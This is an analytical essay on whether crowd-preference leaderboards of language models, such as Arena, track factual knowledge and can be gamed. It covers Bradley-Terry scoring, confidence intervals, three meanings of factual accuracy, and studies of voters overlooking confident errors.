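# Whether crowd-preference leaderboards of language models track factual knowledge, and whether they can be gamed

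## How votes become a ranking, and what counts as factual knowledge

A crowd-preference leaderboard ranks language models by people's choices between two anonymous answers to the same prompt. A statistical method turns these choices into a score for each model, and the leaderboard lists the models by score. The largest such leaderboard, Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings in launch announcements, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), so a good position has commercial value.

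Voters can prefer an answer for any reason, so a high rank may mean that a model knows more or makes fewer mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee either. A high rank is also commercially valuable, which gives companies a motive to raise it by means other than building a better model. Judging whether rankings track knowledge, and whether they can be gamed, requires understanding how votes are collected and what happens to them afterwards.

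### A battle

A battle begins when a visitor to the site types a prompt, as Arena sets no questions of its own. The site sends the prompt to two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes four possible verdicts: the first answer is better, the second is better, a tie, or "both are bad". A visitor who cannot decide may keep chatting with both models until they can. The site reveals the names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that point do not count towards the ranking. A keyword filter removes conversations that mention a model or its maker, since a voter could otherwise identify the models by asking who built them.

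Voters compare answers without a marking scheme, because Chiang and colleagues thought a consistent one would be impractical with so many people. In their data up to January 2024, the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns, so most votes rested on a single exchange. The average answer was 269 tokens (words or pieces of words), perhaps 200 words of English. About 77% of the conversations were in English.

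### From research project to company

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) published the first ranking on May 3, 2023, covering nine models and based on 4,700 votes collected over about a week. Vicuna-13B, a model from LMSYS, the research collective that ran the site, came first. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people and covered more than 50 models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. In September 2024 LMSYS moved the site to its own web address to make it more independent of the group's other projects (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, LMSYS, 2024).

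The founders incorporated the company in April 2025. Its legal name is Arena Intelligence Inc., but it first traded as LMArena, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. Investors put in $100 million that May and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation that Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* called nearly triple the earlier one. The company took its present name, Arena, later that month. It raised another $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena's *$100M in eight months* gave totals for June 2026 of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month. Many of those conversations took place in modes without voting or where votes don't count.

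The company's income comes from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells AI labs and other businesses analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. By June 2026 sales were running at $100 million a year, up from $30 million in December, though The Next Web noted that customers pay for what they use, so the income does not recur automatically. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive, said Arena competes "for the same dollar" as firms such as Scale AI and Surge, which supply the human judgments that labs use to refine their models. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company also passes some of its voters' feedback to developers. It lets providers test private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model that appear in battles under code names.

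Arena earns its money from companies whose products it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, though it is not evidence that anyone has altered a score. In December 2025 LMArena published the code that computes its leaderboards, which is a partial safeguard. Anyone can check the calculation by running the code on the votes the company has released, but outsiders can't reproduce the full leaderboard because those are only a portion of the votes.

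The French Ministry of Culture runs a smaller leaderboard of the same kind, Compar:IA, which opened in 2024. Visitors, most of them writing in French, see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote on them. The site then reveals the models' names and an estimate of the energy each answer used. Since late 2025 it has published a ranking, using the same statistical model as Arena. Compar:IA is publicly funded, so it lacks Arena's commercial tie to the firms it ranks, but its voters are still ordinary visitors stating a preference.

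### From votes to scores

Arena computes its ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, set out in 1952 for experiments that compare things in pairs. Each language model gets a single number for its strength. The probability that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers. If model A has an Arena score of a and model B a score of b, then

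P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

When two models have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A 50-point lead gives odds of 10^(50/400), or about 1.33 to 1, which is a win rate of about 57%. A 100-point lead gives odds of 1.78 to 1 and a win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1 and a win rate of 91%. Chiang and colleagues write the same curve with powers of e instead of 10, and multiplying their coefficients by about 174 converts them to Arena points.

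The software finds the scores by maximum likelihood, which means it chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 64 of 100 battles against B, the best-fitting gap between them is 100 points. Suppose B also wins 64 of 100 against a third model, C. The gap between A and C is then 200 points, and the formula predicts that A will win 76% of its battles with C, even if the two have never met. If they do meet and A wins only 60%, no set of three scores fits all the results exactly, so the software uses the scores that fit best overall. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

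Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 200 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so a score of 1500 is not out of a fixed total. Scores would also stay the same if every model began making twice as many factual mistakes, as long as voters kept choosing between them in the same proportions.

Arena did not start with this method. At its launch it used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts the players' ratings after each game:

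new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result comes from the formula above, and K sets the size of the step. A drawback of this method is that the order of the games affects the ratings. Suppose two models both start at 1000, with K set to 32. A wins the first game and rises to 1016, while B drops to 984. Then B wins. Because A was the slight favourite in the second game, it loses a little more than it gained in the first and ends at about 998.5, with B at about 1001.5. Each model has won once, but B is about three points ahead because its win came last.

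Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but not for language models with fixed parameters. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update on the change of method gave this as one reason for dropping running Elo updates in late 2023. Another was that the site has the complete record of battles and can fit them all at once. The team had already been working around the instability of running updates by shuffling the record 1,000 times and combining the Elo ratings from each order, which gave steady ratings but confidence intervals that were too wide. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) also points out that running updates never converge on the models' true strengths, however many battles there are, whereas fitting all the battles together does, provided that such true strengths exist.

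### Why neighbouring ranks are often ties

Each score is an estimate from a finite number of votes, and Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval around it. Since November 2025 Arena has also given two kinds of rank. The raw rank is the model's place in the list, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own.

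Suppose that model A scores 1500 (interval 1494 to 1506), model B scores 1494 (1489 to 1499), and model C scores 1480 (1475 to 1485). The intervals of A and B overlap, so the votes do not rule out that B is stronger, and Arena's rule counts the two as tied. C is third because its interval lies entirely below the other two. A's six-point lead amounts to a win rate of 50.9% against B, so a headline calling A the best model in the world would overstate the result.

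A rough calculation shows why this happens so often near the top of the table. If we ignore ties and assume evenly matched opponents of known strength, n votes determine a model's score to within about 680/√n points either way. Models in Chiang and colleagues' data had about 8,000 votes each on average, which gives a margin of roughly 8 points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many votes. Leading models are often only a few points apart, so their order can stay unsettled for a long time.

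The interval covers only the noise from a limited number of votes. If voters tend to prefer long answers, for example, more votes will narrow the interval around a score that still reflects that preference. Arena tries to remove the effect of length with style control, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, but the interval cannot show which other preferences affect the score.

### What the model assumes

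The Bradley-Terry model treats each language model as having one strength, the same against every opponent, for every kind of prompt, and at all times. This is a simplification, because a model's score depends on who votes and what mix of prompts they enter. Suppose voters prefer model A on four out of five legal questions and model B on four out of five programming questions. If half of all prompts are legal and half are about programming, the two models tie. If more programmers then start to visit the site, B overtakes A, although neither model has changed.

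Chiang and colleagues do not need the assumption to be exactly true. They cite older statistical results showing that the fitted scores still converge as votes accumulate, and that the intervals remain valid if they are computed with a formula that allows for the statistical model being wrong. In that case, the scores converge on the best single-number summary of the available votes. This is a weaker claim than saying that a true strength exists and the leaderboard has found it.

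The ranking also needs fair sampling, meaning that the choice of which models meet, and how often, should not favour some of them. The mix of opponents can shift a model's score because the formula's correction for easy and hard opponents relies on the one-strength assumption, which is not exactly right. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested several ranking methods on two sets of crowd votes, one of them from Chatbot Arena. They applied each method to part of each set and checked the rankings against win rates in the rest. According to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Bradley-Terry could be accurate, but only when comparisons were spread evenly across the models. Glicko, a rating system from e-sports, gave the most consistent results when they were not.

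Arena samples pairs of models unevenly by design. The sampling rule that Chiang and colleagues describe favours pairs for which another vote would add the most information, often two models of similar strength. To compensate, the software divides the weight of each vote by the probability of drawing that pair. If it draws one pair four times as often as another, each vote on that pair counts a quarter as much. The code that LMArena released in December 2025 likewise reweights models that have had fewer battles. These weights should address much of the Michigan objection, but they cannot replace battles that did not take place, and a pair with few votes and a large weight adds noise.

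Last, the comparisons must link all the models. If two groups of models were compared only within each group, the votes would not determine the distance between the groups' scores. The exact condition is stricter. However the models are divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. A model that had never lost or tied would get an infinite score. With millions of votes, Arena meets the condition easily, but some models can still be linked by few comparisons, especially new models and ones that have left the site.

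All of these assumptions mattered in an early comparison of two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023. LMSYS had been pooling their votes, but began to score them separately when it changed its method. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that corresponds to a 57% win rate for the older one. People who suspected that GPT-4 had become worse could take this as support. LMSYS listed two other possible explanations. The voters and their prompts might have changed over the summer, and the March version, which had left the site at the end of June, had never faced the models that arrived later. To test these explanations, LMSYS brought the March version back, and its win rates held up after 1,000 new votes. This favours the simpler explanation that voters liked it better, though 1,000 votes spread over many opponents is not a lot. Even if voters did like it better,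 the votes don't show whether the June version knew less, made more errors or merely had a less appealing manner.

### Three meanings of "factual"

The Next Web (2026) wrote in January that the leaderboard measures which answer people prefer, not whether the answer is factually correct. In July 2026, Arena launched a second ranking based on both votes and factual accuracy. But "accuracy" and "factual" can refer to at least three different properties, and much of the disagreement about what rankings track comes from confusing them.

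Stored knowledge is the set of facts that a model can recall from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers test it by asking questions with known answers, without giving the model a search engine or documents. Claim accuracy is the share of checkable statements in a model's answers that are true. It depends partly on stored knowledge, but also on which claims the model makes and whether it can look things up. The hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all the questions it does not answer correctly.

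These can differ, as a hypothetical example shows. Two models each answer 1,000 test questions from memory, then write 100 ordinary chat answers that someone checks statement by statement.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions answered correctly | 600 | 450 |
| Answered wrongly | 360 | 110 |
| Declined | 40 | 440 |
| **Stored knowledge** (share correct) | 60% | 45% |
| **Hallucination rate** | 360 of 400, or 90% | 110 of 550, or 20% |
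| Checkable statements in 100 chat answers | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| True statements among them | 2,700 | 960 |
| **Claim accuracy** | 90% | 96% |

P has more factual knowledge, but Q is more reliable on both of the other measures. P's chat answers contain nearly three times as many true statements as Q's, but also 300 false ones, compared with Q's 40. Someone who wants a broad overview and can check the details might reasonably prefer P, while someone who plans to act on the answer without checking it would be better off with Q. An outsider couldn't tell from either person's vote which of the three properties, if any, the voter had in mind.

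The hallucination rate is especially easy to misread because its denominator leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly and the rest wrongly has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 5% of its answers are wrong. A model that answers 20% correctly, answers 40% wrongly and declines the other 40% has a rate of 50%, and 40% of its responses are false. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer rather than declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Estimating how often the model will mislead users also requires the share of all questions it answers correctly.

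Three tests come up often in arguments about rankings. MMLU, from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. It tests stored knowledge mixed with some reasoning, and because each question has four options and no penalty for a wrong answer, guessing can only help a model's score. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions with a single correct answer each. Its grader separates wrong answers from declined ones, so it yields both a figure for stored knowledge and a hallucination rate. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, which models answer without tools. Its main index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, with no penalty for declining. None of these tests measures claim accuracy, which requires researchers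 to split longer answers into separate statements and check each against a source. That process is slower and leaves more room for dispute.

Leading models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer, rather than decline, when they do not know the right one. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, put the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-Omniscience at 59% at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis (October 2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort settings vary, so small differences call for some caution, but the gap between 4% and 59% is far too large for that to matter much. On a question from this test that neither model can answer correctly, GPT-6.2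 Astra will give a wrong answer more often than not, and Gemini 4 Argon will nearly always decline. In a battle, the voter would then be choosing between a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance, quite possibly without knowing that the answer was wrong.

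## The case that preference rankings measure model quality

Chiang and colleagues, who built Arena, had graduate students fact-check a sample of battles and concluded that ordinary voters had sometimes overlooked mistakes. They still judged the votes good enough to rank models by. Other researchers have since found that Arena's ranking largely matches rankings from tests with right answers. The case for preference rankings rests on these findings and on an argument about what a good test should look like.

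### The argument for live votes

Most tests of language models use a fixed list of questions with known answers. Chiang and colleagues object that once the questions are on the web, they can end up in training data, and a model may then score well without being able to handle similar questions. A fixed list also covers only a few of the things people use chatbots for. Many uses, such as drafting a cover letter, have no right answer to mark against.

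Arena's visitors write new prompts every day, so no provider can train on the exact questions beforehand. The prompts also cover many subjects. Chiang and colleagues used software to sort them by topic and got 600 clusters, including poetry, coding, mathematics and medical queries, the largest of which held only 1% of the prompts. This variety matters because some topics separate models much better than others. The team compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using an LLM judge (a language model that picks the better answer in place of a person). GPT-4 won 97% of the time on prompts about programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations, so a leaderboard based on film recommendations alone would barely have separated the two models.

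Voters also don't know which model they are judging, so a famous name can't win votes by itself. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of whether people's standards have changed, used Arena's data partly for this reason. It also used the data because a large and changing public judges the same models over many months, and many of those models are fixed versions. It found that voters' standards have risen. This matters less for a ranking than for an absolute grade, since the same voter judges both models in a battle.

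Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval*, add that individual misjudgements average out over a large number of votes. This is true of random mistakes. Suppose model A deserves to win 60% of its battles with model B, but 30% of voters choose at random. A still leads with 57% of the wins (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%), though its lead shrinks from about 70 Arena points to about 49. Mistakes that consistently favour the same model do not average out. If the same 30% always choose the longer answer, and B's answers are always longer, A wins only 42% and falls behind, however many people vote.

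### Preference as the thing to measure

Some defenders go further and treat preference as what an evaluation should measure, rather than as an inexpensive proxy. Ni and colleagues argue that people use language models by asking for things in their own words, so an evaluation should use real people's requests and judge the answers by what people prefer. They describe meeting users' needs as a crucial goal of building models. On this view, an exam measures the wrong thing if it ranks first a model that gives answers nobody wants.

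Defining quality as what voters prefer is reasonable, but it makes the leaderboard less informative about facts, because a false answer that voters like counts as a good answer. Anyone who wants to infer accuracy from the score has to treat votes as evidence of accuracy as well as preference, and that inference needs testing.

Preferences may also depend on when people are asked, and Arena's voters give theirs just after reading. Someone who later acted on a wrong drug dose might well want to change their vote. Timing matters less for a poem, because nearly everything the reader cares about is on the page, than for a date, which a reader who doesn't already know it can't check just by reading the answer.

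Even people who accept preference as the right thing to measure can ask whose preferences Arena collects. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Ni and colleagues found that prompts from Arena's site were more technical than questions they had gathered from across the web. They call the leaderboard one of the field's gold standards, but not the only indicator of what people want.

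### Checking the crowd against experts

To test the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, served as experts. They saw the prompts and answers without the models' names, checked the facts with a search engine and other outside sources, and chose the better answer. Each battle took them three to five minutes on average.

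The voters agreed with the experts in 73% to 83% of cases, and the two experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues took this as evidence that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the experts' disagreements to prompts with no right answer. They estimated the voters' shortfall at 5 to 10 percentage points and attributed it mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The shortfall was 12 to 17 points in the battles against Llama-2-13B.

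These agreement rates look less impressive once we allow for chance, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles whoever judged them. Against Llama-2-13B, the voters preferred it in 81.2% of battles and the first expert did so in 89.4%. Even if their choices had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 75% of battles (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The last column below gives this chance figure for each pair of judges. The calculation ignores ties, which would lower these figures somewhat.

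| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges compared | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

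In the Llama battles, the voters did little or no better than chance at picking out the cases where an expert preferred the weaker model. They did better in the GPT-3.5 battles, where they agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did. With a sample this small, I wouldn't read much into the difference between the two sets.

The overall win rates are better evidence for the defenders. The voters and both experts put GPT-4-Turbo far ahead of both opponents. Against Llama-2-13B, its win rate was 81% among the voters, equivalent to a lead of about 250 Arena points, and 87% and 89% with the two experts, equivalent to about 330 and 370 points. The voters got the order right but understated the gap, as they would if they made random mistakes. But GPT-4-Turbo was so much stronger that even quite poor judges would have put it first. The study included no closely matched models,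 where a slight bias shared by voters could reverse the order.

### Agreement with tests that have right answers

Ni and colleagues built MixEval, a test that combines real people's questions with objective marking. They found about two million questions that people had written on the web and matched them to the most similar questions in existing tests, which had known answers. This gave them a set of 4,000 questions, including a harder subset of 1,000 called MixEval-Hard. More than half of the 4,000 came from MMLU and the trivia test TriviaQA, so the test relied heavily on factual knowledge.

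The rank correlation with Arena was 0.93 for MixEval and 0.96 for MixEval-Hard. Ni and colleagues list 34 models with both MixEval and Arena scores, from MPT-7B-Chat at 927 Arena points to GPT-4o at 1287. This range is wide, since a 360-point lead means winning about 89% of battles.

Single tests agreed with Arena much less. The rank correlation was 0.78 for GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 0.37 for BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from Google searches) and 0.28 for MBPP (short programming tasks). Ten of 13 general tests had a correlation above 0.5, compared with one of eight specialised tests. A broad mix of questions seems to match voters' preferences better than any single skill. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) also found that multiple-choice tests often predicted Arena ranks best when models could keep answering until they were correct.

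Ni and colleagues also tested models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants, and the two sets of MixEval scores had a correlation of 0.95. They suggested that abilities learned before this training may influence people's preferences more than the training itself does. But the comparison didn't include any votes, so it supports their suggestion only if MixEval is already a good substitute for votes, including how votes respond to the changes in style that chat training produces.

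*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) found that human ratings of chat models correlated strongly with the models' scores on most of 160 standard tests, including several tests of factual recall. The ratings came from 2,104 paid participants, who compared answers from Llama 2 Chat models with answers from GPT-3.5 across 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people rated each comparison on a seven-point scale. Ratings on prompts about safety, or designed to draw out harmful or dishonest answers, tended to correlate negatively with the test scores. Ratings for language help and open question answering were mostly uncorrelated with them.

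The study included many people but only four models, all from one family, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Any two measures that improve steadily with size will rank these models in the same order. Four models have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in 24. Schaeffer and colleagues computed 8,800 correlations (160 tests against 55 categories of human rating), so chance alone would produce about 370 perfect matches. They also predicted each model's ratings fairly well from the other three models, but warned against reading too much into so small a sample.

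Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *IQ Test for LLMs*, looked at which skills go with a high Arena score. They ran 60 models on 44 tasks. The open models had 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and the set also included commercial models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro. They identified eight skills using factor analysis, which finds groups of tasks on which models tend to do well or badly together. Only 13 of the models had Arena scores, and for these the rank correlation between Arena score and the average of the eight skills was 0.73.

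Correlations with Arena varied much more among the separate skills. They were 0.70 for general language understanding, 0.65 for specialist question answering, 0.29 for graduate-level reasoning, and 0.12 for precision, which covers faithful summaries and exact calculation. The correlation was −0.81 for a skill that combined avoiding social bias with judging whether one sentence follows from another. Maimon and colleagues conclude that voters reward fluency and confident recall, and undervalue work that needs careful checking.

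That may be right, but 13 models are too few to establish it. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval around 0.73 at about 0.3 to 0.9 and the one around 0.12 at about −0.5 to 0.6, so the two overlap. The correlations for individual tasks are also unstable. The medical exam MedQA had a correlation of 0.81 with Arena and MMLU had −0.12, although both are multiple-choice tests that draw heavily on knowledge. The −0.81 is harder to dismiss as chance, but it may have arisen because some generally weak models did well on that skill. The best performers on it in the full set included Koala and Falcon-7B, two small models from 2023.

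More recent evidence has the same limits. *RSI Arena* (2026) compared human ratings of ten models, which spanned 365 points, with the models' progress on benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.73. The ratings correlated at 0.77 with results on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but at 0.10 and −0.30 with results on two mathematics competitions. With ten models, a correlation weaker than about 0.65 in either direction can't be distinguished from chance, so the competition results don't show that voters ignore mathematical ability.

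### Why a high correlation says little about the top ten

Most of these correlations cover models of very different strength, but people usually consult a leaderboard to choose among the best few. A ranking can separate strong models from weak ones very well and still be useless for choosing among the strongest.

Suppose Arena and a factual test each rank 20 models. They agree exactly on places 6 to 20 but put the top five in opposite orders, so Arena's first is the test's fifth, and so on. The usual formula for rank correlation is

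ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The top five have differences of 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, whose squares add up to 40. The other 15 add nothing. This gives ρ = 1 − 240/7,980, or 0.97. A reader who saw only that number would think the two rankings nearly identical, yet among the top five the correlation is −1.

Statisticians call this problem range restriction. It doesn't require anything as contrived as a reversed order. Each test has some error, and when the models are close together, the error is large compared with the real differences between them. If the ordinary (linear) correlation over all models is r, and the scores of a smaller group vary k times as much as those of the full set, the correlation expected within the group is

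r × k / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

provided that the scatter around the trend is the same throughout. With r = 0.9 and k = 0.25, the result is about 0.46.

In MixEval's published scores, the rank correlation was 0.93 overall, but I calculate that it falls to 0.66 among Arena's top ten models and to −0.10 among its top five.

| Model | Arena score, May 2024 | MixEval | MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1287 | 87.9 | 64.7 |
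| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1258 | 84.2 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1256 | 88.8 | 62.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1248 | 88.1 | 63.5 |
| Yi-Large | 1239 | 84.4 | 56.8 |

Both orders were partly noise, so the low figures don't prove that Arena had the order wrong. Second and fourth place on Arena were only ten points apart, and the best MixEval scores were within a point of each other. MixEval-Hard, which leaves strong models more room to differ, kept a correlation of 0.92 in the top ten and 0.6 in the top five, so a harder test can recover much of the agreement. Agreement over the whole table doesn't show how much to trust the order at the top, and the leading models need a separate check.

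*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tested how well models predict the effects of changes in companies, offers one such check. Among 11 models, Arena ranked the model that was more accurate on real changes higher in 60% of the 55 possible pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Ranking models by price did better, at 67%. This is weak evidence, because the Arena comparison was made after the fact and forecasting is very different from ordinary chat, but it does show that a model's Arena rank may be a poor guide to how well it does a particular job.

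### Correlation through general ability

Even a high correlation between preference rankings and factual knowledge among the leading models would not show that voters notice factual errors. Larger and better-trained models tend to know more facts, but they also tend to follow instructions more closely, write clearer prose and produce code that works. Voters who never checked a fact could reward these other improvements and still rank the most knowledgeable models near the top.

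This effect can be strong. Suppose a factual test and Arena scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability and have nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, even if voters checked no facts. That is higher than the overall figure from Maimon and colleagues.

Tests of different abilities often agree. *Benchmark^2* (2026) found that IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding, ranked about 90% of pairs of models in the same order (a Kendall's tau of 0.80). This doesn't mean that EQ-Bench measures how well models follow instructions. Ni and colleagues found that the tests that agreed best with Arena also agreed with one another, and suggested that such tests reflect a "true" ranking of models. General ability would explain the pattern just as well, but it would leave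 open which particular abilities voters can see.

Common sense, however, has shown no clear correlation with Arena scores. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) measured how often models agreed with the majority of people about 4,407 everyday statements, and how well they predicted the majority's view. Larger models in the same family generally did better, but across 24 models the correlation between common-sense and Arena scores was only 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.57. GPT-4 was 90 Arena points ahead of GPT-3.5, but their common-sense scores were close, at 78.4% for GPT-4 and 76.8% for GPT-3.5. A strong correlation with Arena therefore carries some information, since an ability can improve with model size and still show no clear link to votes.

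Defenders can fairly reply that a correlation through general ability is still useful. Someone who chooses a model at 1300 points over one at 1100 will probably get more knowledge, even if voters weren't judging knowledge. But this holds only while providers raise their scores by building more capable models. If a provider makes a model's answers more appealing without making it more capable, its score will rise with no gain in knowledge. To find out whether voters respond to accuracy itself, researchers need to compare models of similar general ability that differ in how often they are wrong, or change the facts in an answer and leave everything else the same.

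## The case that voters reward appearance over accuracy

The graduate students who fact-checked battles for Chiang and colleagues needed several minutes for each, but ordinary voters can choose in seconds. They are not paid to take longer and face no penalty for picking an inaccurate answer. Critics conclude that voters go by what they can see at a glance, such as length, a confident tone, tidy formatting or a row of citations.

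Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, similarly argued that paid raters look for shortcuts when a task is laborious. Willison (2025), an outside developer, wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tended to do better with Arena's voters. When Arena launched its factuality ranking, the company acknowledged that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect whether an answer is correct.

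### Surge AI's 500 votes

Surge AI, which sells human evaluation to AI labs, analysed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. The company claims that voters skim for two seconds and click on their favourite, and that the easiest way to climb the ranking is to write longer answers with more headings, bullet points and emojis. It gives the example of a version of Llama 4 that Meta tuned for the leaderboard.

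Surge AI gives two examples of votes for a wrong answer. In one, the winning answer said that Dorothy speaks a certain line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly said that she speaks it when she arrives in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so at equal depth the rectangular one holds 84% more batter. Surge AI thinks the cake-pan answer won because it looked more confident, though only the voter could confirm that.

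In both votes, the winning answer contained an error that a little effort would have exposed. These cases prove that such votes happen, but the 52% disagreement rate doesn't measure how often, because two people can agree on every fact in a pair of answers and still prefer different ones. One may want more detail or a warmer tone. Surge AI doesn't say how much of the 52% reflects factual mistakes and how much reflects taste. It also doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them, or whether those judges knew how the original voter had voted.

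The treatment of ties also matters a great deal. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. The first answer won 35.8% of the battles, the second won 36.7%, and the other 27.5% were ties or "both bad" verdicts. If Surge AI's judges had picked among these three outcomes at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed with about 34% of votes, so agreement of 48% would be somewhat better than chance. If the analysis left ties out, chance agreement would be 50%, and the votes would have had no relation to the judges' opinions.

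Other studies make that last reading hard to believe. Chiang and colleagues' experts agreed with 73% to 83% of votes and disagreed with each other in only 10% to 21% of cases, although those battles were lopsided. In *Search Arena*, by Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), three experts judged 100 battles between models with web search and agreed with 68% of the votes, excluding ties. Surge AI's 52% disagreement rate is therefore well above the usual rate. The voters may have been careless, but Surge AI could also have counted ties differently or picked unusually contentious battles.

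Surge AI competes with Arena, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. If labs decide that unpaid votes are worthless, they have more reason to buy judgments from it. This interest makes the missing method a more serious problem, though it isn't evidence that the number is wrong.

### Paid raters miss errors too

Controlled studies give better evidence, because researchers can identify the wrong answers before asking people to judge them. Hosking and colleagues ran an early one in 2023. In their first experiment, crowdworkers checked 900 texts, mostly by language models of the time, for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Six of the ten kinds of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

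The second experiment varied the models' tone through hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they knew it very well. Crowdworkers then marked the factual errors, and the authors carefully checked a sample themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
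| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the authors did in the cautious answers, but fewer than a tenth as many in the assertive ones. The authors found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it, though they could not tell which caused which.

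The sample had only about 60 answers per style, so each rate could be off by some ten percentage points, but the gap in the assertive answers is too large for sampling error to explain. The authors also acknowledge that their own judgments were not strictly unbiased.

These crowdworkers earned a median of more than £13 an hour and had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they still missed most of the errors. This supports the critics' view of human judgment, but it weakens Surge AI's emphasis on Arena's voters being unpaid, because paying people doesn't help much unless they also have the time and skill to check.

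*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment with a different design. Participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. They gave correct answers an average rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a small difference given the standard deviation of about 0.9. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 55% of the time.

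The participants did care about accuracy. After the researchers revealed which answers were right, average trust rose by 0.45 for the correct answers and fell by 1.42 for the incorrect ones. Before that, participants had trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and Arena voters are never told which answers are right.

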